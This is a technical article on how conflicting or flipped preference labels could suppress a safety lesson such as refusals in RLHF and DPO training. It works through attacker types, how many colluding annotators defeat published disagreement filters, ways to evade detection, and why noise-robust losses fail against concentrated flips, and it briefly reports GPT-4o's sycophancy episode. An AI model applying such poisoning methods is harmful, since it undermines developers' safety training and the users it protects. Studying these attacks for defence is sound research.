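# Using conflicting labels to suppress lessons in preference training

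## Preference training and the ways an attacker could use conflicting labels

Preference training uses comparisons to shape a language model's behaviour. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes answers like it more likely. Developers use the method for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone, helpfulness and knowing when to decline a request. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) now lists preference training as one of several stages, alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

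Preference labels often conflict, because labellers make mistakes and sometimes sincerely disagree. Many training methods therefore drop comparisons with conflicting labels or give them less weight. An attacker who can supply labels might exploit this by creating disagreement about one chosen behaviour, so that the model learns little or nothing about it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

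A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks one answer as better. Suppose a user asks how to make a poisonous gas at home. Answer A declines and answer B complies. This is a refusal pair, and its correct label favours A. Many such pairs teach the model a lesson, in this case to refuse requests for help with poisons. The part of the dataset that teaches a lesson is called its slice.

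Developers usually sample the two answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. They then buy labels from a data vendor or hire annotators. Annotators may rate the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, which developers commonly reduce to a binary label before training. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other, so it may still be a bad one. Language models now do much of the labelling too, but the companies behind the leading models do not disclose what share. The amount of data varies widely. Lambert reports that OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 33,000 prompts, while the open Tülu 3 recipe uses roughly a million preference pairs.

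The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single score for an answer. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that a labeller prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the margin. If the reward model gives the refusal a score of 2.0 and the compliant answer 0.5, the margin is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the refusal is about 0.82. Adding the same amount to both scores would not change the margin or the probability.

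Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is small when the model already scores the response labeled as preferred well above the other. For the refusal pair, the loss is 0.20 with the correct label and 1.70 with the wrong one. At this point, a correct label pushes the margin between the two scores up with strength 0.18, while a wrong label pushes it down with strength 0.82. Once a model has learned a lesson well, each wrong label therefore moves it further than each correct one.

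In the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point, the reference model. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drawing on earlier work, the best solution to this trade-off has a simple form:

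$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The left side is the trained model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a margin of 1.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.5, ideal training multiplies the reference model's odds of answer A over answer B by $e^3$, or about 20. With a margin of zero, it leaves those odds unchanged.

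Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round, so that a reward can be read off the language model itself as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

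for a pair in which A is the preferred answer. Developers can minimise this directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers during training. Bad labels then act on the language model itself, and the developer has no intermediate set of scores to inspect first.

### What an attacker can change

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. For preference data, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes label flips, which swap the preferred and rejected answers in existing pairs, from data injection, which adds new pairs. An attacker who can only flip labels cannot add new comparisons or change the size of the dataset. *Cost-Minimized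 Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) places label flipping at the stage where annotators compare candidate answers and return a label.

Flipped labels also occur without an attacker. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes adversarial flips from the random noise caused by annotation errors and limited expertise. Random errors are scattered across the dataset, while an attacker can concentrate every flip on one subset. Distributed computing researchers call the worst case a Byzantine participant, meaning a contributor who may send anything, including reports coordinated with other attackers. A method that handles annotators' random errors well may offer no protection against Byzantine annotators.

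### One refusal pair, three outcomes

Suppose that ten annotators label the poison-gas pair, and that all of them would favour the refusal if they were honest.

An attacker who controls nine of them and flips their labels reverses the lesson. The margin that best fits the labels is about −2.2, so the model learns that complying is better.

Flipping five of the ten labels cancels out the other five. The loss for the pair becomes $-5\log\sigma(m) - 5\log\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This loss is lowest at $m = 0$, so the model learns nothing about this choice from the ten labels together. If the attacker flips fewer than five, the margin shrinks but still favours refusal.

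Now suppose the attacker flips only three of the ten labels. Training with the ordinary loss would still teach refusal, because the labels favor it seven to three. But if the developer keeps only pairs on which at least 80% of annotators agree, the filter discounts the pair by dropping it, along with its seven correct labels. Other pipelines give contested pairs less weight, or subtract a penalty from the reward where the reward model is unsure, which may weaken the lesson without removing it. The attacker needs three flips instead of five only because of the 80% threshold, which is invented for this example. Discounting would take even fewer flips under a stricter rule, and it is impossible in a pipeline with no such rule.

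In suppression, the attacker cancels or discounts a chosen lesson while the rest of training proceeds normally. This gives the attacker less than reversing the lesson does. By the formula for the trained model, a zero margin leaves the odds of refusing the same as in the reference model, so a model that learned to refuse during instruction tuning may continue to refuse. The model may also learn the missing behaviour by generalising from pairs about neighbouring topics. To have much effect, the attacker would probably have to spread the conflicting labels over a whole slice and choose a lesson that the model does not learn elsewhere.

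### Who could supply the labels

Access differs a great deal from one kind of attacker to another.

| Attacker | Prompts | Answers | Labels | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | In some projects | No | Their own | No |
| User giving feedback | Their own | Only through the wording of the prompt | Their own votes | No |
| Contributor to an open dataset | In contributed pairs | In contributed pairs | In contributed pairs | No |
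| Compromised platform | All | All | All | Yes |

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a malicious annotator who writes prompts and labels the answers but cannot write the answers. This setup is based on a dataset published by Anthropic, in which the same annotator chose each prompt and ranked both answers. The paper notes that giving these two tasks to different people could make the process more robust. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that annotators on the same project could talk with the model about anything they liked.

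That arrangement complicates suppression, because agreement counts can't detect a conflict when each pair is labelled only once. Conflict can exist only between similar pairs, where it might show up as uncertainty in the reward model. An annotator who writes prompts could create pairs that closely resemble the target pairs and mislabel them. An annotator who controls only the labels has to wait for the vendor to assign the right pairs.

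Ordinary users have less control over the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who chooses prompts and votes answers up or down, while the model writes every answer. Such an attacker can still word a prompt so that the model sometimes gives the unwanted answer, and then vote for it. Developers have tended to regard user feedback as low-risk, partly because they assume that pooling feedback from many users dilutes any one user's influence. Hillel and colleagues challenge this assumption with experiments. Casper and colleagues observed that cost gives companies a reason to rely on user feedback anyway.

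User votes have already affected the behavior of a major product without an attack. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) in check. It began to withdraw the update four days after starting the rollout. In this case one reward signal outweighed another, which is different from conflicting labels on a pair. Still, the case shows that ordinary votes reached the training of a widely used model, and it suggests that new feedback can erode a restraint that earlier training had maintained.

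A contributor to an open dataset can write whole preference pairs. Public datasets save developers the expense of collecting their own, and *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an attacker injects pairs into two widely used ones. To suppress what a model learns from refusal pairs, a contributor could leave those pairs unchanged and add similar ones with the opposite label. Exact copies would be easy to find, but rewording them would make them harder to detect.

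The strongest attacker controls the training software. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a malicious training platform with a built-in classifier that finds preference pairs on a chosen topic and flips their labels before training the reward model. In the paper's scenario, the customer wants a less toxic model and the platform works against that aim. An attacker with this much control has little need to exploit a rule that discounts conflicting labels, since it could delete the pairs or rewrite the loss. Manufactured disagreement is more useful to annotators, users and contributors, who can influence training only through the developer's rules.

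### Why an attacker might choose suppression

Reversing a lesson leaves evidence, since an auditor who reads the affected data finds dangerous answers marked as better, and a tester who sends the finished model a dangerous request may see it comply. Suppression by discounting resembles routine data cleaning. Preference data is noisy, and developers expect to discard some of it; Lambert notes that the early batches of a vendor contract usually lose the most to quality problems. A contested refusal pair among the discarded data would look much like any other pair on which annotators failed to agree. The developer's own rule would have removed it, and the attacker would not have needed a majority of the labels.

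An attacker can also hide reversal, however. Rando and Tramèr made it depend on a secret trigger word, and their poisoned reward models stayed accurate on ordinary test pairs. Suppression can also be detected. A developer who counted discarded pairs by topic could see that one topic had lost far more than the others. Tests of the finished model might also reveal the gap, but only if someone tests for that behaviour. When OpenAI released the April 2025 update, it had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, whereas its safety evaluations, which can block a launch, concentrated on direct harms by malicious users. Refusal of plainly dangerous requests is therefore among the more closely tested behaviours, and an attacker might do better with a narrow class of requests that no standard test includes.

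It is not yet known whether an attacker who controls a realistic share of the labels could make training discount a chosen lesson while everything else appeared normal. Published datasets help answer this by showing how often honest annotators disagree about refusals and what developers do with the disputed pairs. Theory can establish how many flipped labels cancel a lesson under a given loss, and how well robust aggregation (combining contributions by a rule such as a median, which limits the effect of bad ones) resists coordinated attackers. Controlled experiments measure what poisoned labels do to trained models and which honest pairs the defences wrongly discard. Simulations of coordinated raters on Community Notes provide relevant evidence from outside language models. Community Notes is the system on the social network X that shows a note only when raters who usually disagree both find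 it helpful.

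## Observed disagreement among annotators and how published datasets handle it

Developers publish rules much like the invented 80% threshold in the poison-gas example, and honest annotators disagree often enough to trigger them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites early agreement rates of about 73% among OpenAI's labellers and about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose at random.

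### How often annotators disagree, and about what

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual votes behind two datasets whose publishers had at first released only the combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs with four annotators each. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five each, including contested pairs that NVIDIA left out of its release. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

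To find out why, the team read samples of diverging pairs from both datasets and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause of disagreement | What annotators differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which reading of the prompt is right | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
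| Aesthetic taste | Quality of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How expert the reader is | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether safety concerns should limit the answer | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

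The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. The percentages are rough, since they come from small samples and the three coders agreed only moderately on the causes. Still, it is fairly clear that annotators mostly disagreed about length, layout and what the user wanted, and that outright errors explained a minority of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects differences between people and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise.

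Standard training does not automatically give less weight to pairs that annotators disagree on. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on either the majority label or all the individual votes, and both kinds of model favoured one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones.

### Disagreement over refusals and harm

Disputes over whether to comply or refuse made up 5% of the diverging MultiPref pairs, or about 2% of the whole dataset. The figure for HelpSteer2 is about 1%. These numbers depend heavily on how many refusals each dataset contains. An attacker, or a developer watching for one, would find it more useful to know how often honest annotators disagree when a pair contains both a refusal and a compliant answer, but that rate can't be calculated from the table.

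Other evidence suggests that refusals are among the more divisive subjects. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict when annotators would disagree, and used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations with chatbots. They read the 50 prompts ranked most divisive and found that in 21 of them (42%), the answers differed over whether to comply or refuse. A filter aimed at the most contested prompts would therefore probably affect refusals more than most topics, though the 42% doesn't measure how often people disagree about refusals, because the team picked those prompts for their divisiveness.

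The requests that annotators disagree about tend to be borderline. One MultiPref prompt asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, and another asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. Reasonable people can want a model to answer either. Few would want it to give a recipe for poison gas in the home, and annotators seem to agree much more on clear cases like that. Wang, Zheng and colleagues illustrated a strong preference with a refusal to give out a singer's home address.

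Several recent papers measured agreement on a simpler question, whether an answer counts as a refusal at all. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two annotators labelled 100 answers as full, partial or no compliance and agreed on every one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), three annotators disagreed on about 11% of answers to a set of 450 test prompts, many of them safe requests that sound dangerous. Three annotators in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) were unanimous on 39 of 50 answers. Much of the disagreement is over answers that partly comply. Annotators for *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) agreed on under half of the partial refusals. People who disagree about whether an answer is a refusal may also disagree about whether it is the better answer, but none of these four papers measured that.

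Judgements of harm vary too, even within one person. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers chose prompts likely to divide opinion, so their data can't show how often annotators normally disagree either. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the same ratings for people who had scored two versions of one request differently. Two of the prompts asked, in different words, how to override the safety controls of a nuclear reactor. About 24% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart, and one gave 100 to one wording and 0 to the other. So even a plainly dangerous request can get inconsistent ratings when its wording is technical.

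When people had split between a refusal and a compliant answer on MultiPref pairs, the language model that Zhang and colleagues used as a judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%, and called the rest ties. Models seem poor at predicting when people will disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the division of human votes, on data that included HelpSteer2. Where people were most divided, reasoning models beat comparable chat models in only 18% of matched tests. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites evidence that model judges of harmfulness can do little better than chance on the unusual inputs that safety testers write. A developer who replaces several human annotators with one model will see less disagreement, partly because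 the model's labels don't show where people would have disagreed.

### What published datasets do with contested pairs

For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had three annotators score each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale. If the scores differed by more than 2, two more annotators scored the answer. The team kept the three scores that agreed most, then dropped any prompt where those scores still differed by more than 2 for either answer. This last step removed about 10% of the samples. Across all checks, the team and its vendor, Scale AI, discarded roughly half of the annotations they had collected, including those from annotators who consistently disagreed with their colleagues.

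The researchers knew they were discarding some honest opinions. They set the limit at 2 as a compromise, because annotators can differ because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding of the task.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a companion dataset, records direct comparisons between two answers. Annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), on a scale that left out zero to keep them from staying neutral. The team again kept the three closest votes for each pair, and discarded the pair if those votes were too far apart. For example, votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair is discarded. This step removed about 10% of pairs. The team then averaged the three votes for each remaining pair, rounded to the nearest whole number, and excluded the 22% of pairs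 that came to 0. Together the two steps removed about three pairs in ten.

As a result, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.49 for the raw votes to 0.88 for the final dataset. Someone who sees only the final dataset would think the annotators had rarely disagreed.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) handled disagreement in much the same way in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has over 40,000 pairs. They kept the scale from −3 to +3, the three closest votes and the limit of 2. They also released the pairs that average 0 but did not train reward models on them. A further rule is stricter and removes a pair if even one annotator marks it as having no valid answer.

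Removing contested pairs can make a reward model less accurate. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on different sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries. The model trained on a mix of contested and agreed comparisons was more accurate than the one trained only on those with the highest agreement. Training only on the most contested comparisons gave clearly worse results. Developers therefore have good reason to limit disagreement in their data, but not to require unanimity. A milder filter would also give an attacker fewer opportunities to suppress lessons with conflicting labels.

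#### Reward models as voters

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has only one label per pair, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues used reward models in place of multiple annotators. They trained ten models on the same pairs in different random orders, then averaged the margin by which the models scored the annotator's chosen answer above the rejected one. A large positive average indicated strong agreement with the original label. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected answer higher on average.

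To check this, the team had GPT-4 label part of the data. Its labels matched 96% of the originals where the average margin was highest, 54% where the margin was near zero, which is hardly more than chance, and only 16% where it was lowest. The team then flipped the labels that looked wrong, which made the reward model more accurate. They also smoothed doubtful labels, which means treating each one as probably rather than certainly right.

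This recipe, now nearly three years old, shows how correcting labels can help or hurt a developer. If an attacker flipped a few labels in a large refusal slice, the ten models' predictions would mostly match the honest majority, and the recipe would flip those labels back. With about half of the labels flipped, the average margins would be near zero, and the developer would smooth honest and false labels alike. With more than half flipped, the honest labels would start to look like mistakes. Because all ten models learn from the same data, their predictions are not independent checks on it.

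#### Weighting instead of removal

Ghafouri and colleagues describe filtering or down-weighting high-disagreement items as current practice. They are concerned that many ratings do not express a real preference. In another dataset, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One of their suggestions for reward model training is to multiply each example's loss by a weight that is lower for annotators who contradict themselves or for items on which ratings vary a lot between annotators.

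Such a scheme would have no sharp threshold for an attacker to cross. Suppose the weight fell linearly from 1 for a unanimous pair to 0 for an even split. With ten annotators, each flipped label up to the fifth would reduce the weight by 0.2. The three flips that removed the poison-gas pair under the 80% rule would leave it with a weight of 0.4, so training would still teach the lesson, but more weakly.

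Weighting annotators by whether they contradict themselves catches people who answer at random, but an attacker who always votes for compliance would pass. An attacker could exploit the other kind of weight, which reduces the influence of items with high variance. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to keep genuine differences of opinion, so they do not recommend treating all disagreement this way. They leave open whether their weights would improve a reward model.

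*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) introduces a training loss that gives less weight to a pair when a general reward model scores the answer the annotators rejected much higher than the one they chose. This loss would reduce the influence of false votes for compliance, provided the general model had learned to reward refusals.

### Counting votes under the HelpSteer3 rule

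A refusal pair shows how many attackers the HelpSteer3 rule can withstand. The example assumes a developer who copies the rule for safety data, because NVIDIA's team filtered out potentially unsafe prompts before annotation and the dataset itself should contain few such pairs, if any.

Suppose the second answer is the refusal. Honest annotators vote +2 (the refusal is better), and attackers vote −3 (compliance is much better). The two votes are 5 points apart, so any set of three votes that includes both kinds exceeds the limit of 2.

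| Annotators on the pair | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Pair removed | Pair removed | Label reversed |
| Four | Refusal still preferred | Pair removed | Label reversed |
| Five | Refusal still preferred | Refusal still preferred | Label reversed |

Reversing a label takes three attackers in every row, because they must supply all three of the votes that the developer keeps. Removing a pair takes one attacker when there are three annotators and two when there are four. With four annotators, the developer discards a single attacker's vote as an outlier, but two attackers leave no three votes that agree. On these votes, no number of attackers can get a five-annotator pair removed for disagreement, because two attackers still leave three honest votes that match perfectly, and a third reverses the label.

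With three annotators, any single vote for the other answer keeps the pair out of reward model training, so an attacker can vote −1 instead of −3 and look like someone who found the compliant answer slightly better. Against two votes of +2, a −1 makes a gap of 3, which removes the pair. If the two honest annotators vote only +1, a −1 stays within the limit, but the average is one third, which rounds to 0, and the developer does not train on the pair.

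How much a single attacker can influence a pair's label depends largely on why some pairs get four or five annotators. Under the HelpSteer2 procedure, if a lone attacker caused a large disagreement, two more annotators would be added, and if both were honest, the attacker's score would be discarded. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 annotators per sample, so about a fifth of samples must have gone to five if the team followed this procedure strictly. In their main account of HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues say they required three to five independent annotators but don't explain what determined the number. If the number did not depend on disagreement, a single hostile vote could still affect pairs with three annotators.

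Both of the HelpSteer preference datasets let annotators vote that neither answer was valid, an option meant for answers so bad that choosing between them is pointless. One attacker can remove a pair with this vote, whether the pair has three annotators or five. Using it repeatedly on clear and polite refusals, where it would seem out of place, might draw attention.

An attacker also has to be assigned the right pairs. If attackers make up 5% of a large pool and the vendor assigns work at random, about 14% of pairs labeled by three annotators will have at least one attacker. Only about one in 8,000 will have three, so removing pairs is far easier than reversing them. To remove half of the pairs in a slice, attackers would need to be about a fifth of the pool, or roughly 1,300 people in a project the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, which used over 6,400 annotators. Small specialist groups are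 more exposed. The dataset covers 13 languages besides English, and Indonesian makes up only about 2% of the multilingual part, or some 170 pairs. A handful of colluding annotators could be a large share of the people qualified to label those pairs.

### Why ordinary disagreement gives an attacker cover

If a dataset has 10,000 pairs and honest disagreement normally removes 10% of the pairs on every topic, the developer expects to lose about 1,000. If 100 of the pairs concern one class of dangerous request and attackers got all of them removed, the total would rise to about 1,090, or 10.9% of the data. Hardly anyone would investigate that increase, since the share of pairs lost varies much more than this between projects.

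A count by topic would show that the slice lost 100 pairs instead of about 10. A more patient attacker might aim to remove only 40. If honest disagreement removes 10% of pairs on average, chance would rarely push the loss above 16 in 100, so 40 should also stand out to a developer who knows that 10% is normal for this topic. But nobody has published a normal rate for refusal pairs. A developer who had read that 39% of MultiPref pairs diverge, and that refusals are especially divisive, might not find a loss of 40 pairs unusual.

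A dishonest vote can also look honest, since some people really are more permissive than others. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the less consistent half of the annotators scored prompts about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not have screened for it in advance. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent people changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, or about 11% if all 150 were included, though the paper's headline figure is 18.6%.

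This cover works much better for some lessons than for others. HelpSteer3-Preference annotators had to justify each vote in a sentence or two, and for HelpSteer2 at least two people reviewed every annotation. An annotator could easily write a plausible sentence in favour of answering the question about pets, but one in favour of the poison-gas recipe would alarm any reviewer who read it. An attacker would do better with requests whose danger is hard for a layperson to see, such as the technical reactor prompts, where honest ratings already vary widely. Vendors that look for coordination across many pairs might still catch a group of labellers that always votes together.

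Attackers would also have to know, or guess, which rule the developer applies. NVIDIA published its rules, and other developers can copy them, but none of the papers on these datasets reports that anyone has exploited one. The leading laboratories have said much less about their own data. Wang, Dong and colleagues complained in 2024 that Meta had disclosed little about the preference data for Llama 2 beyond its size, over a million comparisons. They added that for Llama 3 Meta had given only a combined figure of 10 million samples for fine-tuning and preference training. An annotator working for such a company would see the labelling guidelines but might not know what the company does with a pair after annotators have voted on it.

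## Theory of conflicting labels in standard and noise-robust losses

Contested pairs that survive a developer's filters go into training, where the loss function determines how much the model learns from their labels. Under the standard loss, a lesson weakens gradually as more of its labels are flipped, and it is cancelled completely only when half of them are. Researchers have designed several other losses to tolerate bad labels. Some of these are based on the assumption that errors are spread evenly over the dataset, and they give almost no protection when an attacker concentrates the flips on one lesson.

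### How flipped labels cancel a lesson

Suppose that honest annotators would all prefer the refusal, and that an attacker flips a share $f$ of the labels on the pair. If $m$ is the margin in favour of refusing, the average loss is

$$L(m) = -(1-f)\log\sigma(m) - f\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(m) - (1-f)$. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when the predicted probability of preferring the refusal equals the share of honest labels. Solving for the margin gives

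$$m = \log\frac{1-f}{f}$$

| Labels flipped | Best-fitting margin | Odds of refusing, relative to the reference model (β = 0.5) | Initial push towards refusal, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No upper limit | No upper limit | 100% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 81 times | 80% |
| 25% | 1.10 | 9 times | 50% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 2.25 times | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

The third column comes from the formula for an ideally trained model, in which a margin of $m$ multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{m/\beta}$. A smaller β makes the lesson harder to cancel. With a β of 0.1, a common choice in experiments, a slice with 40% of its labels flipped would still multiply the odds of refusing by about 58, and one with 48% flipped would multiply them by about 2.2. An attacker would therefore have to flip nearly half of the labels to cancel the lesson in a fully trained model.

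### Similar pairs, regularisation and short training

The formula assumes that each pair's margin can change independently of the others, which is not true of a language model. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes a model for each case. A tabular model has a separate parameter for every combination of prompt and answer. A log-linear model computes its scores from features that many prompts and answers share, so a label on one pair also changes the margins of pairs with similar features.

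A lesson can survive conflicting labels on one pair if the model learns shared features from similar pairs. Suppose that an attacker flips five of the ten labels on the poison-gas pair, and that the dataset also holds 30 honest labels on pairs that the model treats as practically the same. Five of the 40 labels, or 12.5%, are then flipped, and the best-fitting margin is 1.95 instead of 0. Shared features can also help an attacker suppress a lesson. If an attacker adds 100 mislabelled variants to a slice of 100 honest refusal pairs with one label each, the shared margin falls to zero. Real models lie somewhere between complete sharing and none, and the theory does not determine where refusals of a particular kind fall.

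Regularisation, meaning any penalty that discourages large changes, generally helps the attacker because it pulls every margin towards zero, where the attacker wants the target's margin to be. For example, adding $0.05m^2$ to the loss would limit the margin for unanimous labels to 1.63 and reduce the margin at 40% flips from 0.41 to 0.29. DPO has no separate term of this kind. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the pull towards the reference model is built into the loss, because DPO measures rewards relative to that model.

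The length of training matters too, and the DPO gradient shows why. Let $y_w$ be the answer that the recorded label prefers and $y_l$ the other one, and let $g$ be the DPO margin in the label's favour. The loss is $-\log\sigma(g)$, and its gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-g)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. The factor $\sigma(-g)$ sets the size of the update in that direction, and it is largest for labels that contradict the model's current margin.

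Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* that training usually begins with the language model and the reference model as identical copies. Every margin therefore starts at zero, even for a request that the model is already inclined to answer. At first, each label pushes with strength 0.5, so honest and flipped labels partly offset each other, leaving a net push of $0.5(1-2f)$. The last column of the table shows this as a share of the push from clean labels. With 40% of labels flipped, the lesson starts at a fifth of its normal speed, and a short training run may end long before the margin reaches even 0.41.

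Wu and colleagues saw a similar slowdown when training a model to generate film reviews with positive sentiment. They swapped the labels on a random 10% or 30% of the preference pairs and trained for one pass through the data. The more labels they swapped, the more slowly the model moved away from its reference, and its reward was lower. With 40% swapped, lowering β, which lets a model move further from its reference, did not restore the performance reached with clean data.

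### Losses for randomly flipped labels

Conservative DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 2023 proposal by Mitchell, treats each label as having a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Its loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label and for the opposite label:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)$$

The strength of the push becomes $\sigma(-g) - \varepsilon$, which reaches zero once the model agrees with the label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and turns negative beyond that. This stops the model from becoming too sure of any single label, but when flips have already weakened a lesson, smoothing weakens it slightly more. If an attacker flips 40% of a slice's labels and the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 2%, the slice's margin falls from 0.41 to 0.39. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the same loss to smooth labels when training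 reward models, so their method has the same effect on the labels it smooths.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that the conservative loss is biased: averaged over random flips, it does not equal the loss on clean labels. Their robust DPO subtracts the opposite-label term instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, the average of this loss is exactly the DPO loss on clean data. With $\varepsilon = 0$ it reduces to ordinary DPO. The correction works only for rates below one half, and it becomes expensive as the rate rises. For log-linear models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained model's average reward and the best achievable one is at most of the order of

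$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs, provided that the starting model covers the feature space well. To keep the same bound when 40% of labels are flipped, a developer would need 25 times as many pairs. In experiments with random flips on film reviews and Anthropic's HH data, robust DPO did better than both ordinary and conservative DPO.

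### Flips concentrated on one slice

An attacker has no reason to flip labels evenly. If one flips 40% of the labels in a slice that makes up 5% of the dataset, and no others, the overall flip rate is 2%. A developer who estimated that rate perfectly would set $\varepsilon = 0.02$ in robust DPO.

In a slice where the true share of flips is $f$, the correct direction receives a total weight of $(1-f-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ in the corrected loss and the wrong direction receives $(f-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For this slice the weights are 0.604 and 0.396, against 0.6 and 0.4 without any correction. The best-fitting margin is

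$$m = \log\frac{1-f-\varepsilon}{f-\varepsilon} = \log\frac{0.58}{0.38} \approx 0.42$$

Ordinary DPO gives 0.41, so the correction achieves almost nothing.

Robust DPO set to 40% for this slice alone would give the wrong direction a weight of zero and recover the lesson, though with a noisier training signal. Applying 40% to the whole dataset would not work, because the other 95% of pairs are clean. Each of their labels would push the model with a strength between 2 and 3, however well the model had already learned it. In ordinary DPO, the push never exceeds 1 and fades as the model learns.

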